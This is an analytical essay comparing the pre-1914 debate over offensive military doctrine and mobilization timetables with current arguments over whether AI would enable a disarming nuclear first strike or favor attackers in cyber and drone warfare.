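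In Russia, one group of generals wanted to attack Germany and another wanted to attack Austria-Hungary. No civilian had the authority to choose, so the army planned both offensives, with too few troops for either.

Snyder put less weight than Van Evera on the fear of losing a day or two. Armies assembled well back from the frontier so that a surprise attack could not overrun them, and they did not all rush to mobilize when Austria-Hungary sent its ultimatum. *The Ideology of the Offensive* (Snyder, 1989) argues more broadly that a doctrine can make peace unstable even when the weapons do not, because armies may shape doctrine to their own needs.

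### Allies who needed rescuing

In *1914 Revisited* (1986), which Knowledge Should Be Free also summarizes, Scott Sagan objected that the offensive plans had political purposes. A state that stays behind its own fortifications cannot help an ally on the other side of the enemy. Russia had to attack Austria-Hungary to protect Serbia, France had to attack Germany to protect Russia, and Germany had to attack Russia to protect Austria-Hungary. Defensive plans would have reduced the incentive to preempt but also weakened the threats that protected allies. France took a defensive approach in the 1930s and could do little for its eastern European allies in 1938 and 1939. States that wanted territory also needed offensive plans. FPRI's *The Outbreak of the First World War* likewise traces the German and Austro-Hungarian offensives to their leaders' political ambitions.

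Sagan also denied that attacking was hopeless. Defenders had an advantage, but an attacker with enough men in the right place could still win. Germany in particular could hope to defeat France quickly because Russia was slow to mobilize, Liège was poorly protected, and Britain might stay out.

The debate was also about nuclear weapons. Van Evera took 1914 as a warning against weapons designed to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces, while Sagan thought such weapons would make American promises to defend Europe more believable. Snyder and Sagan continued the argument in *The Origins of Offense and the Consequences of Counterforce*, a published exchange included in a Belfer Center collection.

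Van Evera's article already contains a partial answer to Sagan. States depend more on their allies when they think they could not hold out alone. If France had trusted its own defenses, it would have needed a quick Russian attack less and could have urged caution on Russia with less fear of losing the alliance. This answer works less well for Serbia, which was far weaker than Austria-Hungary and had good reason to want Russia to attack on its behalf.

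### What the German planners expected

Keir Lieber argued in *The New History of World War I* (2007) that German leaders provoked the war to dominate Europe, not out of fear that their enemies would move first, and that they knew it would almost certainly be long and bloody. His account challenged the premise that they misjudged modern war.

Knowledge Should Be Free summarizes evidence from the historian Stig Förster's work on the German general staff. The elder Moltke thought Germany could not repeat its quick victory of 1870–71, because every country could now move troops to its defense by rail. Schlieffen never found a convincing way to defeat France in his war games. Senior officers wrote that if the first campaign did not bring victory, battles of attrition would follow, with enormous losses. The younger Moltke, the elder's nephew and chief of staff in 1914, decided against invading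 the Netherlands because Germany could keep trading through a neutral neighbor in a long war. Officers who understood these dangers best were among the most active in calling for war.

Lieber also drew on Terence Zuber, a former American army officer who used files from East German archives that opened after 1990. Zuber claimed that the Schlieffen plan was never a real war plan. In his view, Schlieffen wrote his 1905 memorandum to show that Germany needed a bigger army, which is why the memorandum included units that did not exist. Other historians reject much of this, and Zuber's website lists years of exchanges with Terence Holmes, Robert Foley and Annika Mombauer. Lieber's evidence that the staff feared a long war does not depend on whether Zuber is right.

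German commanders held different views about how long a war would last. 1914-1918-online's *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions* reports that Schlieffen was convinced France would fall within weeks, while the younger Moltke came to expect a long war whatever the plan achieved. The plan grew out of a wish to prevent a war of attrition, according to 1914-1918-online. Fear of a long war could therefore lead a general to gamble on a quick victory. Even a general who expected a long war might want to begin it on enemy soil, which was one purpose of the offensive plans, according to Lieber.

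Lieber is less convincing on Britain. He argues that Germany had been nearly certain since 1911 or 1912 that Britain would fight, and that it asked for British neutrality in July without expecting to get it. But on 26 July Jagow said he was sure of England's neutrality, and Cambridge Blog's *Beginning the Great War* (2014) calls the belief in Berlin that Britain would stand aside "the great mystery". Sagan's account, in which the army always planned for British entry while the politicians assumed they could avoid it, fits both kinds of evidence.

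Snyder answered Lieber in *Defensive Realism and the "New" History of World War I* (2008). In *Better Now Than Later* (2014), he asked why all the continental great powers thought 1914 was a good year for war. They could not all have been right that time was against them, so a simple model in which one side rises and the other declines cannot explain their choices. According to a summary by SIWPS, Columbia University's institute for war and peace studies, Snyder attributes those choices to each power's domestic politics and its worries about its allies. The historian Marc Trachtenberg also found preventive thinking in Russia and France as well as Germany, in a paper discussed in an H-Diplo/ISSF forum (2017). If he and Snyder are right, an explanation based only on German ambition is incomplete.

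### August to December 1914

In the west, French attacks into Alsace-Lorraine failed with heavy losses and left too few men to meet the Germans coming through Belgium. The Germans came close to Paris before the French and British stopped them on the Marne in September. By the end of the year the armies faced each other from lines of trenches hundreds of miles long.

Sagan takes the near capture of Paris as proof that the German plan was reasonable, and blames its failure mainly on the younger Moltke's decision to move troops to Alsace-Lorraine. Van Evera thinks the plan came close to succeeding only because the French plan was just as foolish, and that a French army on the defensive would have smashed the Germans at the frontier. The end of the campaign supports the view that defenders had the advantage, because Joffre used the railways to shift troops against the German right wing, as Schlieffen's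 own war games had shown a French commander could do.

The fighting in the east was more mobile. Russian forces drove the Austro-Hungarians out of most of Galicia, in what is now southern Poland and western Ukraine. Russia rushed its invasion of East Prussia to relieve France, and the invasion ended in disaster at Tannenberg. But it led Moltke to send two corps east before the battle on the Marne, which helped France, as Sagan's argument would predict. Serbia drove back Austro-Hungarian invasions in August and December, although it benefited from Russia's attack in Galicia.

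In 1914, attacks could gain much ground, especially where armies were thinly spread, but they could not force a great power out of the war. The younger Moltke's private expectations were more accurate than the slogans Van Evera collected.

### Cause, aggravation or rationalization

Lieber's evidence suggests that in Germany, some of the best-informed doubters of the attack were among those most eager for war. If faith in the attack had caused the war, the doubters should have been more reluctant than the believers. That faith also does not easily explain why war came in 1914 and not earlier. German officers already held it in December 1912, when Germany had decided to back Austria-Hungary in a likely war with Russia over Serbia. According to Cambridge Blog, the threat of British intervention deterred Germany. By July 1914 the politicians had become more hopeful about Britain and more worried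 about Russia. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, Fearon found "decidedly mixed" support for the broader claim that offensive advantages cause war.

If belief in the attack was a rationalization, its holders would have shown confidence in public, doubted it in private and tampered with inconvenient evidence. The German war game of 1912, the worries that disappeared from Schlieffen's drafts and the French officers' campaign for longer service all fit this description. But people can come to believe their own rationalizations, and Snyder describes a younger generation of German officers who had absorbed Schlieffen's doctrine without the elder Moltke's reservations.

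The argument that belief in the attack made the crisis worse is strongest outside Berlin and Vienna. French and Russian leaders could fear losing territory or battles through delay even if they did not want a war. The British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, later wrote that he had been impatient with suggestions that he should restrain Russia, whose mobilization did not seem unreasonable to him. Van Evera attributes this to the lack of a defensive alternative. Russia's war plans were offensive, so Britain could only ask it to stay unprepared or accept preparations that alarmed Germany. Belief in the attack left leaders in these capitals with fewer safe choices, even if it had not created the crisis.

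The German decision is harder to classify, because fear of Russia's growth could have come from a belief that attacking was easy or from fear of being outnumbered in a long war. The general staff's estimates of whether German defenses in the east could hold against the army Russia was expected to have by 1917 would help distinguish the two. If the planners expected those defenses to break quickly, their belief in the attack helped drive them to preventive war. If they expected the defenses to hold for years and still recommended war in 1914, they were acting on ambition or fear of attrition, and a more accurate view of how hard it was to attack might not have stopped them.

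## Whether AI favors the attacker

The officers who overrated the attack before 1914 misjudged weapons that their armies already had, whereas governments today would have to judge AI weapons that mostly do not exist. The claim that AI favors the attacker could mean that AI would enable a strike that disarms a nuclear power, which would remove the protection it gets from its second-strike capability. It could also mean that AI would improve cyberattacks and drones, which could change who wins battles but leave that protection in place.

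### The case for a disarming strike

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case that AI favors the attacker in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his June 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to supply billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could make a century of military progress in less than a decade. The country that had them could destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival used them. Better sensors and analysis would find even the quietest submarines and mobile missile launchers. Swarms of tiny drones would slip across the border to sabotage weapons and kill commanders. Robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every missile the rival had left. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months might be enough if AI progress were fast enough, because the first superintelligent systems could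 shut down an ordinary military by hacking alone.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed that rivals deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, hold a similar view. Rendall and colleagues cite them alongside Aschenbrenner for the same fears about submarines, launchers and missile defense. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare a country that alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes this comparison and calls this family of views the "dominance doctrine". Its adherents expect automated AI research to widen a small lead until the leader can easily neutralize everyone else's defenses.

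Aschenbrenner's main historical evidence is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but a coalition with technology twenty to thirty years ahead beat it in a hundred-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 troops and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the war is evidence only about conventional armies. For missile defense, he cites Iran's attack on Israel with 300 missiles, of which Israel and its allies reportedly stopped 99 percent. If those missiles had carried nuclear warheads, three would still have gotten through.

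### Fearon's reply

James Fearon, whose bargaining model gives the condition for a stable peace, answered these claims in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He writes that AI would undo the effects of nuclear weapons only if it made possible either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defense, and he considers both unlikely. He means this argument to apply to superintelligence as well as to lesser systems.

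Fearon starts from the fact that a nuclear-armed state can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear forces make it quite safe from invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads and still hasn't been able to coerce North Korea into giving up its nuclear weapons. So a country that grew enormously rich through AI could not use its wealth to conquer a nuclear power. Fearon compares conflicts between great powers before 1945 to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares nuclear powers to bidders at an auction, where each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war and the side that cares more can outlast a stronger one. An AI lead would be decisive only if it left the other side unable to create any risk of nuclear war.

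A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers that may be hidden or in the air, and buried stores of weapons, all at nearly the same time. Suppose there are 200 targets and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying them all is only about 13 percent. If the chance for each target rises to 99.9 percent, the chance of destroying them all rises to about 82 percent, which still leaves nearly a one-in-five chance of nuclear retaliation.

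The attacker also could not confirm those percentages. Engineers can improve an air traffic system because it runs every day and they see what goes wrong. A disarming strike would happen once, against an enemy trying to make it fail. Planners could only simulate it, and Fearon points out that AI might improve the simulations, but it would be very hard to tell whether it had. The failures also might not be independent, since one mistake in software shared by every weapon could spoil the whole attack. Simpler operations already go wrong in this way. On the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran in 2026, a strike killed about 150 people at an elementary school. According to Arquilla, in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, people blamed data that predated the school's opening a decade earlier and that nobody had checked against recent satellite images.

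Defenders can also make their weapons harder to find. Fearon relies here on Edward Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which examines whether AI could make a disarming strike possible. The attacker would need sensor fusion, which means combining readings from many kinds of sensors into one picture of where every weapon is. Geist argues from theoretical computer science that this task is intractable, meaning that no computer could do it in a usable time, and that defenders can make it even harder by adding decoys. This claim is stronger than Fearon's and more open to challenge. Intractability results usually rule out a fast method that solves every case exactly, but approximate methods can still work well. Delivery companies, for example, plan good routes even though finding the best possible route is intractable. An approximate answer is much less useful to someone planning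 a nuclear strike, however, because a few missed missiles could destroy several cities.

Some information is unavailable to any computer. If a general chooses between plans by tossing a coin in private, an AI cannot predict the choice because it lacks the data needed to predict the toss.

An attacker might try to disable the enemy's command system instead of its weapons. Fearon proposes disconnecting the system from outside networks much more rigorously than today, and protecting the radio links that must remain with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. He adds that the damage would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before communications returned. He admits that he does not know what the defense would be if AI could brainwash or blackmail the people in the chain of command.

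Fearon considers perfect missile defense even less likely than a perfect first strike. An attacker can use hypersonic missiles, or weapons that travel part of the way in orbit, and change their course at random. It can add decoys, or avoid missiles by using undersea drones or hiding bombs in the enemy's country in advance. A colleague suggested to him that if AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

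Fearon objects to arguments that credit AI with any power the laws of physics allow. On that assumption, every threat is possible and no policy can guard against it. Even racing for such powers would make no sense, he says, because nobody could trust their own government with them. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of and still be likely, as viruses were before modern medicine. That is a good reason to keep watching for surprises. It gives a government much less guidance on whether to race, attack or wait, because the government cannot compare the risks of each without some idea of what the weapon would do.

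### Partial success and lost time

An attacker might not need a perfect first strike, because missile defense would let it tolerate some failures, as Pimpale notes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* Suppose a first strike destroys 95 of a rival's 100 single-warhead missiles. Without missile defenses, the remaining five would all get through. If defenses stop each one with 90 percent probability, the chance that none gets through is about 59 percent.

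A 41 percent chance of losing at least one city would deter almost any government that was otherwise at peace, but it might not deter one that expected an attack within hours. Under Ellsberg's formula, a government that expects to suffer less damage if it strikes first will do so at a lower perceived risk of being attacked. Fearon accepts that AI could improve a first strike's chance of success against a rival that did nothing in response. He doubts that leaders would plan such an attack in cold blood, and thinks the greater danger is that two governments in an intense crisis would each fear the other's strike. AI could therefore weaken crisis stability well before it made a disarming strike reliable.

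Fearon's argument also depends on the rival having time to respond. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online forum post, imagines that the United States had acquired a complete force of intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers. The Americans would have been tempted to strike before the Soviets caught up, and the Soviets would have been tempted to preempt them. In reality, technology advanced slowly enough for each side to protect its forces. If AI compressed decades of military research into a few years, the country that was behind might not have time to do so.

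Fearon replies that even a brilliant design needs funding, manufacturing and training before it becomes a usable weapon. This delay mostly helps the defender. Covering the oceans with new sensors is a huge industrial project, whereas a rival could add decoys or move its submarines fairly quickly. But Aschenbrenner's robot factories would shorten the attacker's delay, and a rival unaware of the threat might start its countermeasures too late. Fearon also acknowledges that efforts to restore a second strike may bring heightened risks of their own. A bomb hidden abroad is hard to guard, and a missile that accepts no signals after launch cannot be recalled.

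### Cyberattacks and software repair

Cyber operations already provide evidence from actual use. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were using AI agents that worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. But the agents exploited only familiar weaknesses and were easy to detect. The NCSC thought standard security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. David Chismon, one of its chief technology officers, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defenses are not yet mature enough to rely on.

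A week later the NCSC went further in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models prompted the warning by solving the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute has built, even though the institute had not planted a flaw for them to find. Attackers may therefore soon be able to do more than exploit other people's carelessness.

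Defenders can use the same abilities to find flaws first. In early November, Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. He said the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

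After a defender's AI model finds a software flaw, the people who maintain the software still have to write a fix, and its users have to install it. In the meantime, an attacker with a similar model may find the same flaw.

Defenders may be able to rule out some flaws altogether through formal verification, in which programmers write a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property and a computer checks the proof. Such a proof covers every case within its stated limits, so a defender no longer has to find each flaw of that kind before an attacker does. The limits can be narrow. For example, a proof that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size would not protect against a stolen password.

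The NCSC's reports are weak evidence about nuclear command systems, which governments isolate and guard, because they cover companies and public bodies, many of which neglect basic precautions. Fearon even suggests that cyber weapons could discourage war between well-matched opponents. A general who suspects that an enemy has penetrated his networks will be less sure that any complicated operation will work, and attacking is usually more complicated than staying put. This reasoning fails if one side can clear intruders out of its own networks while crippling its rival's. Fearon does not know whether that is realistic.

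### How the balance shifts as both sides invest

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2021), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe asked what happens when attackers and defenders both get more of the same capability. In simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit software flaws, they found that extra investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later. The same pattern could hold for AI that mainly lets both sides do more of what they already do.

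A simplified version of the cyber case shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender have the same chance, p, of finding each one. If the defender fixes everything it finds, the attacker can use only the flaws it found and the defender missed, an average of 100 × p × (1 − p). If the defender fixes only a fraction f of what it finds, the average is 100 × p × (1 − fp).

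| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws if the defender fixes all it finds | Usable flaws if the defender fixes a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 30% | 21 | 28 |
| 50% | 25 | 44 |
| 70% | 21 | 58 |
| 90% | 9 | 70 |
| 100% | 0 | 75 |

When both sides search badly, better tools help the attacker, because the defender misses most of what the attacker finds. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, further improvement helps the defender if it fixes every flaw it finds. If the defender fixes half or less of what it finds, better tools never reduce the number of unfixed flaws the attacker finds.

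The example leaves out some practical factors. The two sides may run similar models and find the same flaws, which would help a defender that repairs quickly. But an attacker may need only one flaw. Even if both sides found 99 percent of the flaws and the defender fixed all the ones it found, the attacker would still have about a 63 percent chance of having at least one it could use.

On land, Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern depends on how densely troops cover the front. Small armies cannot guard a whole frontier, so an attacker can look for a gap. As both armies grow, the gaps close and the defender benefits more. Something like this happened in 1914, when attackers kept gaining ground in the thinly held east after the western front had settled into trenches. Cheap drones might have a similar effect by letting a modest force watch and fire on every part of a long front.

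### Drones and conventional forces in recent wars

Drones helped Azerbaijan, the attacker, in its 2020 war with Armenia over the enclave of Nagorno-Karabakh. Feffer, in *Artificial Intelligence vs. Human Stupidity*, quotes a Washington Post report that Azerbaijan's Israeli and Turkish drones destroyed Armenian weapons and opened the way for a swift advance. Many of the Armenian air defenses were old Soviet models that could not cope with drones. The two sides had invested very unequally, so the war is poor evidence about what happens when both have modern drones.

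Russia and Ukraine both have large numbers of drones. Arquilla describes how a Ukrainian operator can guide several drones to the battle area and pick out targets before AI takes over for the final approach. The attack can then continue even if the Russians jam the radio link. He credits these drones with helping to slow the Russian army, which has gained less ground per day than the British did on the Somme in 1916. According to *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, Russia had carried out roughly 2,800 strikes by mid-2024 with the Lancet, a drone that costs about $30,000 to $35,000, often against equipment worth millions. Cheap weapons have made expensive equipment vulnerable on both sides, but they have not made rapid advances possible again.

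Fearon expects AI to favor defenders on land because attackers have to cross open ground, where better surveillance and targeting make them easier to hit. In a 2019 war game at Fort Benning in Georgia, which Arquilla describes, a small defending force that used AI to manage its surveillance soundly beat a much larger attacking force that relied on people. One exercise is weak evidence, but its result is consistent with what has happened in Ukraine.

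In the Iran war of 2026, the attackers did most of their damage from the air. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* mentions claims that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Arquilla gives an average of around 500 a day for the opening weeks. AI may have helped the United States find and hit targets faster, but it did not solve the older problem of turning bombing into a political victory, and Tehran did not submit. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Drones and the War in Iran*, Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, said Iran had given up the conventional fight from the start and used thousands of cheap drones instead, apparently without AI.

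Jervis's distinction implies that AI could make territory harder to take and still favor the side that strikes first. Ukraine, though on the defensive at home, smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields. Fearon thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific, where their bases are already vulnerable to missiles, at the start of an attack on Taiwan. An invasion might still fail, but exposed aircraft and missile launchers would give both sides a reason to fire early. Fearon proposes dispersing and hiding conventional missiles, the way nuclear powers protect their second-strike forces. He admits that the delay before such changes take effect could matter a great deal.

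### What leaders believe

Belief in a disarming strike can cause a war even if such a strike is impossible. Van Evera thought that mistaken faith in the attack caused war in 1914, and Karl Mueller, in another chapter of Kreps and colleagues, puts more weight on what leaders believe about AI than on what it can do. A government might overestimate its ability to disarm a rival, or wrongly fear that the rival will soon be able to disarm it. The fear takes less evidence to produce. An American president would need great confidence in an untested plan before ordering a strike, but a Chinese leader who gave such a plan even a small chance of success might put missiles on higher alert. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to launch their weapons.

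American officials have great confidence in military AI. The White House wants the armed forces to "aggressively adopt" it, and the Pentagon has ordered the Department of Defense to become an "AI-first" fighting force, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Air Force generals and others in the Pentagon have told Arquilla that they hope AI will finally allow strategic bombing to win wars. This confidence could grow into a belief that AI makes it possible to disarm a nuclear power, though none of these statements concerns that. General staffs before 1914 were similarly confident, expecting each new weapon to help the attack.

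Amadori and colleagues cite mainly researchers and technology executives for the dominance doctrine. One is Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who wrote that a temporary lead in AI could become a "durable advantage". It is harder to establish how far such ideas have reached into government. Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, notes that Ivanka Trump, the president's daughter, publicly praised Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. Her praise makes it likely that people close to power have heard the argument, but it is weak evidence that any of them accepts Aschenbrenner's claims about nuclear weapons.

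American policy does not fit well with a belief that a few months' lead in AI would let one country disarm the other. Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips and has allowed the sale of Nvidia's H200 to China under certain conditions. A government that held this belief would have little reason to sell its rival the hardware. China's public conduct shows even less sign of the belief. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance comes almost entirely from people associated with the United States. Chinese leaders may say something different to each other in private, and the secrecy around nuclear planning in both countries would hide most of the direct evidence.

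Russia is a clearer case of a government acting on this kind of fear. Fearon writes that American missile defenses, and the American withdrawal from the treaty that had limited them, appear to have contributed to Russia's decision to develop Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile defense could stop. He says no reliable defense against a large nuclear attack exists, so Russia was guarding against what the United States might be able to do later. Russia responded by building a new weapon rather than attacking.

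## Whether mobilization timetables forced the decision in 1914

A government can believe that attacking would be to its advantage and still wait. The events of the last week of July 1914 only partly support the popular account that statesmen could no longer wait once the first army mobilized, because their generals' railway timetables allowed no pause. Germany's plan did leave almost no gap between mobilizing and fighting, but the people who gave the orders mostly knew that.

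### Where the trains led

Germany expected to fight France and Russia together, but its army was too small to attack both at once, so the Schlieffen plan sent most of it west first. A small force would hold the eastern frontier in the meantime. *France Mobilizes, Germany Declares War on Russia* (Sass, 2014) explains that the staff allowed six weeks to defeat France before turning east because they thought Russia would need about that long to assemble its troops. The six weeks therefore began when Russia mobilized, whether or not Germany had. If Germany spent a week negotiating while Russia mobilized, it would have five weeks left to beat France.

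The need to capture Liège made the schedule even tighter. The younger Moltke had decided to respect Dutch neutrality, so his two northernmost armies had to pass through a narrow strip of Belgium between the Dutch border and the Ardennes hills. The forts of Liège blocked the way, and the armies needed the city's railway junction. Moltke planned to seize the city in the first days of mobilization, with brigades at peacetime strength that would not wait for their reservists. Van Evera's *The Cult of the Offensive* treats this as a kind of preemption, an attack meant to forestall the other side's defensive preparations. German mobilization thus included invading a neutral country within days.

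The Russian and Austro-Hungarian plans contained nothing so immediate. On 29 July the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, told the German ambassador that Russian mobilization was far from meaning war, and that the army could stand under arms for weeks without crossing the frontier. He had an obvious reason to say so, but recent experience supported him. In *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), the political scientist Dale Copeland points to the winter of 1912–13, when Austria-Hungary and Russia kept forces mobilized on their common border from December to March and the crisis ended peacefully. However, neither had called up its whole army, so the precedent fits a partial mobilization better than a general one.

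Austria-Hungary's plan was even designed so that its chief of staff, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, could switch the bulk of his forces between the Serbian and Russian fronts. According to Manfried Rauchensteiner's *The First World War*, a history of the Habsburg monarchy's war, Conrad said he had to know where to send them by the fifth day of mobilization, and that until then he could stop or reroute the trains with little loss of time. When he tried to reroute them at the end of July, his railway officers told him it would cause chaos. Part of the army traveled to the Serbian front first and reached the Russian front late. The timetable seriously affected where Austria-Hungary's soldiers fought, but Vienna had already chosen war.

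### Taylor's thesis

The British historian A. J. P. Taylor gave the popular account its name in *War by Timetable* (1969). In his version, statesmen used mobilization as a threat and expected their rivals to back down. When the rivals stood firm, the only plans available ran through to the end, and the result was a war nobody had decided on. Barbara Tuchman had drawn a similar picture in *The Guns of August* (1962), in which heads of state try to back away but "the pull of military schedules dragged them forward". Henry Kissinger, whose later warnings about the United States and China drew on the same history, blamed a political and a military "doomsday machine". Herwig's *"Military Doomsday Machine"?* (2011) sets out to refute that idea.

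During the Second World War, the Italian journalist Luigi Albertini had already published a more careful version of this argument in a huge study of the 1914 crisis. According to 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War*, Albertini placed the "final, definite responsibility" on the German planners, whose mobilization plans ensured war. But he also blamed the politicians in Vienna and Berlin who had gambled on a local war, Sazonov for misunderstanding the mobilization plans, and the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, for not warning Germany clearly enough.

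Taylor did not always blame the railways. In 1945 he traced the war to Germany's domestic crises, and in *The Struggle for Mastery in Europe* he blamed the incompetence of the Kaiser and Bethmann Hollweg and the ambitions of the German generals. His timetable thesis holds only if leaders either did not know what mobilization would set off or could not stop it once they found out.

### From 24 to 29 July

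Russian ministers met on 24 July, the day after Serbia received the ultimatum, and again with the tsar on the 25th. They resolved to stand by Serbia even if that meant war. They also approved measures that would let the army mobilize faster later, such as recalling officers from leave and bringing troops back from training camps. They hoped to keep all this secret, which Trachtenberg takes as a sign that they knew the danger, since they could have taken harmless steps openly. He cites a Russian document from November 1912 that recommended "clever diplomatic negotiations" to calm the enemy while such preparations went ahead. General Sergei Dobrorolsky, who ran the army's mobilization section, later wrote that after 24 July the war was "already a decided thing". Trachtenberg thinks this may go too far, and the tsar's behavior a few days later supports that doubt.

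Germany soon learned of Russia's secret measures. The historian Ulrich Trumpener's research on German intelligence showed that the army authorities in Berlin knew more about them than the published diplomatic papers suggest. On 28 July Moltke warned that Germany's position was becoming "from day to day more unfavorable". He was already under the kind of pressure Taylor described, before any great power had ordered a general mobilization.

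According to *The First World War*, Moltke also drafted the demand that Belgium let German troops march through on 26 July, before Russia had ordered even a partial mobilization. Staff officers draft many papers that nobody uses, so the date does not prove that Germany had decided on war, but Moltke was getting ready to carry out his plan before Russia's mobilization gave him much reason to hurry.

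Sazonov sent mixed signals. On 27 July he told the German ambassador that the powers should build a "golden bridge" for Austria-Hungary and find a way to punish Serbia without destroying its sovereignty. At about the same time he cabled Paris that Russia would reject any pressure to moderate its position. He may have been ready to bargain, or buying time for the army. Historians still do not know what he would have offered.

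After Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July, Sazonov, the Russian foreign minister, wanted to mobilize only the four military districts facing Austria-Hungary, to warn it without threatening Germany. His generals objected that they had no workable plan for this, and that improvising one would disrupt a general mobilization if Russia needed it later. Military planning did narrow the government's choices here, because the army had prepared properly only for general mobilization.

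By the evening of 29 July the tsar had approved general mobilization, and the order was at the St Petersburg telegraph office, ready to send. At about half past nine he canceled it, after a telegram from the Kaiser persuaded him to make another attempt at peace. The army sent out the order for partial mobilization around midnight instead.

### From 30 July to 1 August

Bethmann Hollweg had supported a local war against Serbia partly because he thought Russia was bluffing. Russia's partial mobilization made him doubt this. Grey also warned Germany that Britain would probably join a continental war, but offered to obtain satisfaction for Austria-Hungary if it accepted mediation. Soon afterwards, at about three in the morning on 30 July, Bethmann telegraphed Vienna that Germany would not let itself be dragged into a "world conflagration", and he pressed the Austrians to accept a negotiated settlement.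 But later that day Moltke bypassed the chancellor and urged the Austro-Hungarian staff to mobilize against Russia at once.

In the afternoon Sazonov went to see the tsar, who did not want to be responsible for sending thousands of men to their deaths. Sazonov replied that Russia had to meet a war fully armed and in the best possible conditions. The tsar gave way around four o'clock, and the order for general mobilization went out about two hours later. Meanwhile, the French were advising Russia to announce that it was slowing its preparations but continue them anyway.

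Berlin received confirmation of Russia's general mobilization shortly before noon on 31 July and proclaimed an "imminent danger of war" early in the afternoon. At about half past three, Germany sent Russia an ultimatum to stop all measures against Germany and Austria-Hungary within twelve hours. The German ambassador delivered it around midnight. The tsar had already told the Kaiser that it was technically impossible to stop mobilizing, but that his troops would take no provocative action while talks continued. This promise meant very little to Berlin, because every day of Russian mobilization used up time that the Schlieffen plan needed. Germany declared war on Russia on the evening of 1 August.

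Germany had ordered its own mobilization at five that afternoon, about an hour after France. Soon afterwards a telegram from the German ambassador in London seemed to promise that Britain would stay neutral, and keep France neutral, if Germany did not attack in the west. The Kaiser wanted to send the whole army against Russia. Moltke refused, saying that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men and that they would arrive in the east as a disorderly crowd without supplies. His staff had stopped updating its separate plan for an eastern deployment in 1913. The Kaiser insisted at least on halting the division due to enter Luxembourg that evening. At around eleven, after London made clear there was no such offer, he told Moltke to go ahead.

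The Kaiser and Moltke were arguing over which enemy to attack, and marching east would still have meant war with Russia. Writers often describe the dispute as one in which the emperor had to give way because of the railways. But he held most of the advance at the frontier for several hours, although a small party had already crossed into Luxembourg and had to be called back. After the war General von Staab, a railway specialist, published a detailed argument that he could have moved much of the army east within about two weeks. If he was right, Moltke's unwillingness to depart from his plan limited the Kaiser more than the trains did.

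### What the leaders understood

Trachtenberg has argued since the early 1990s that governments did not lose control in July 1914. About a week before Russia ordered mobilization, Bethmann Hollweg said that if it did so, Germany could hardly go on talking, because it would have to strike immediately to have any chance of winning. The Russians understood the German plan and hoped to get far enough ahead in secret to make it fail. On this evidence, the tsar and his ministers knew on 30 July that they were probably choosing war.

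Herwig reaches a similar conclusion by looking at who made the decisions. In each capital, roughly five to ten people decided, with a few more in the British cabinet. The tsar and the Kaiser each refused war at some point in the crisis, then changed their minds after others in these groups persuaded them. The alliances did not work automatically either. Germany had no treaty duty to help Austria-Hungary in a war that Austria-Hungary had started, and Italy, an ally of both, stayed neutral on those grounds. The exception was the alliance between France and Russia, which committed both to mobilize if Germany or one of its allies did.

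Governments also gave up time for political reasons, which they could not have done if the timetables had forced their decisions. 1914-1918-online notes that they put looking like the victim ahead of the military benefits of a sudden strike. Bethmann Hollweg resisted his generals' pressure to move sooner for several days and waited for Russia to mobilize first, which helped him win the support of German socialists and trade unions for the war.

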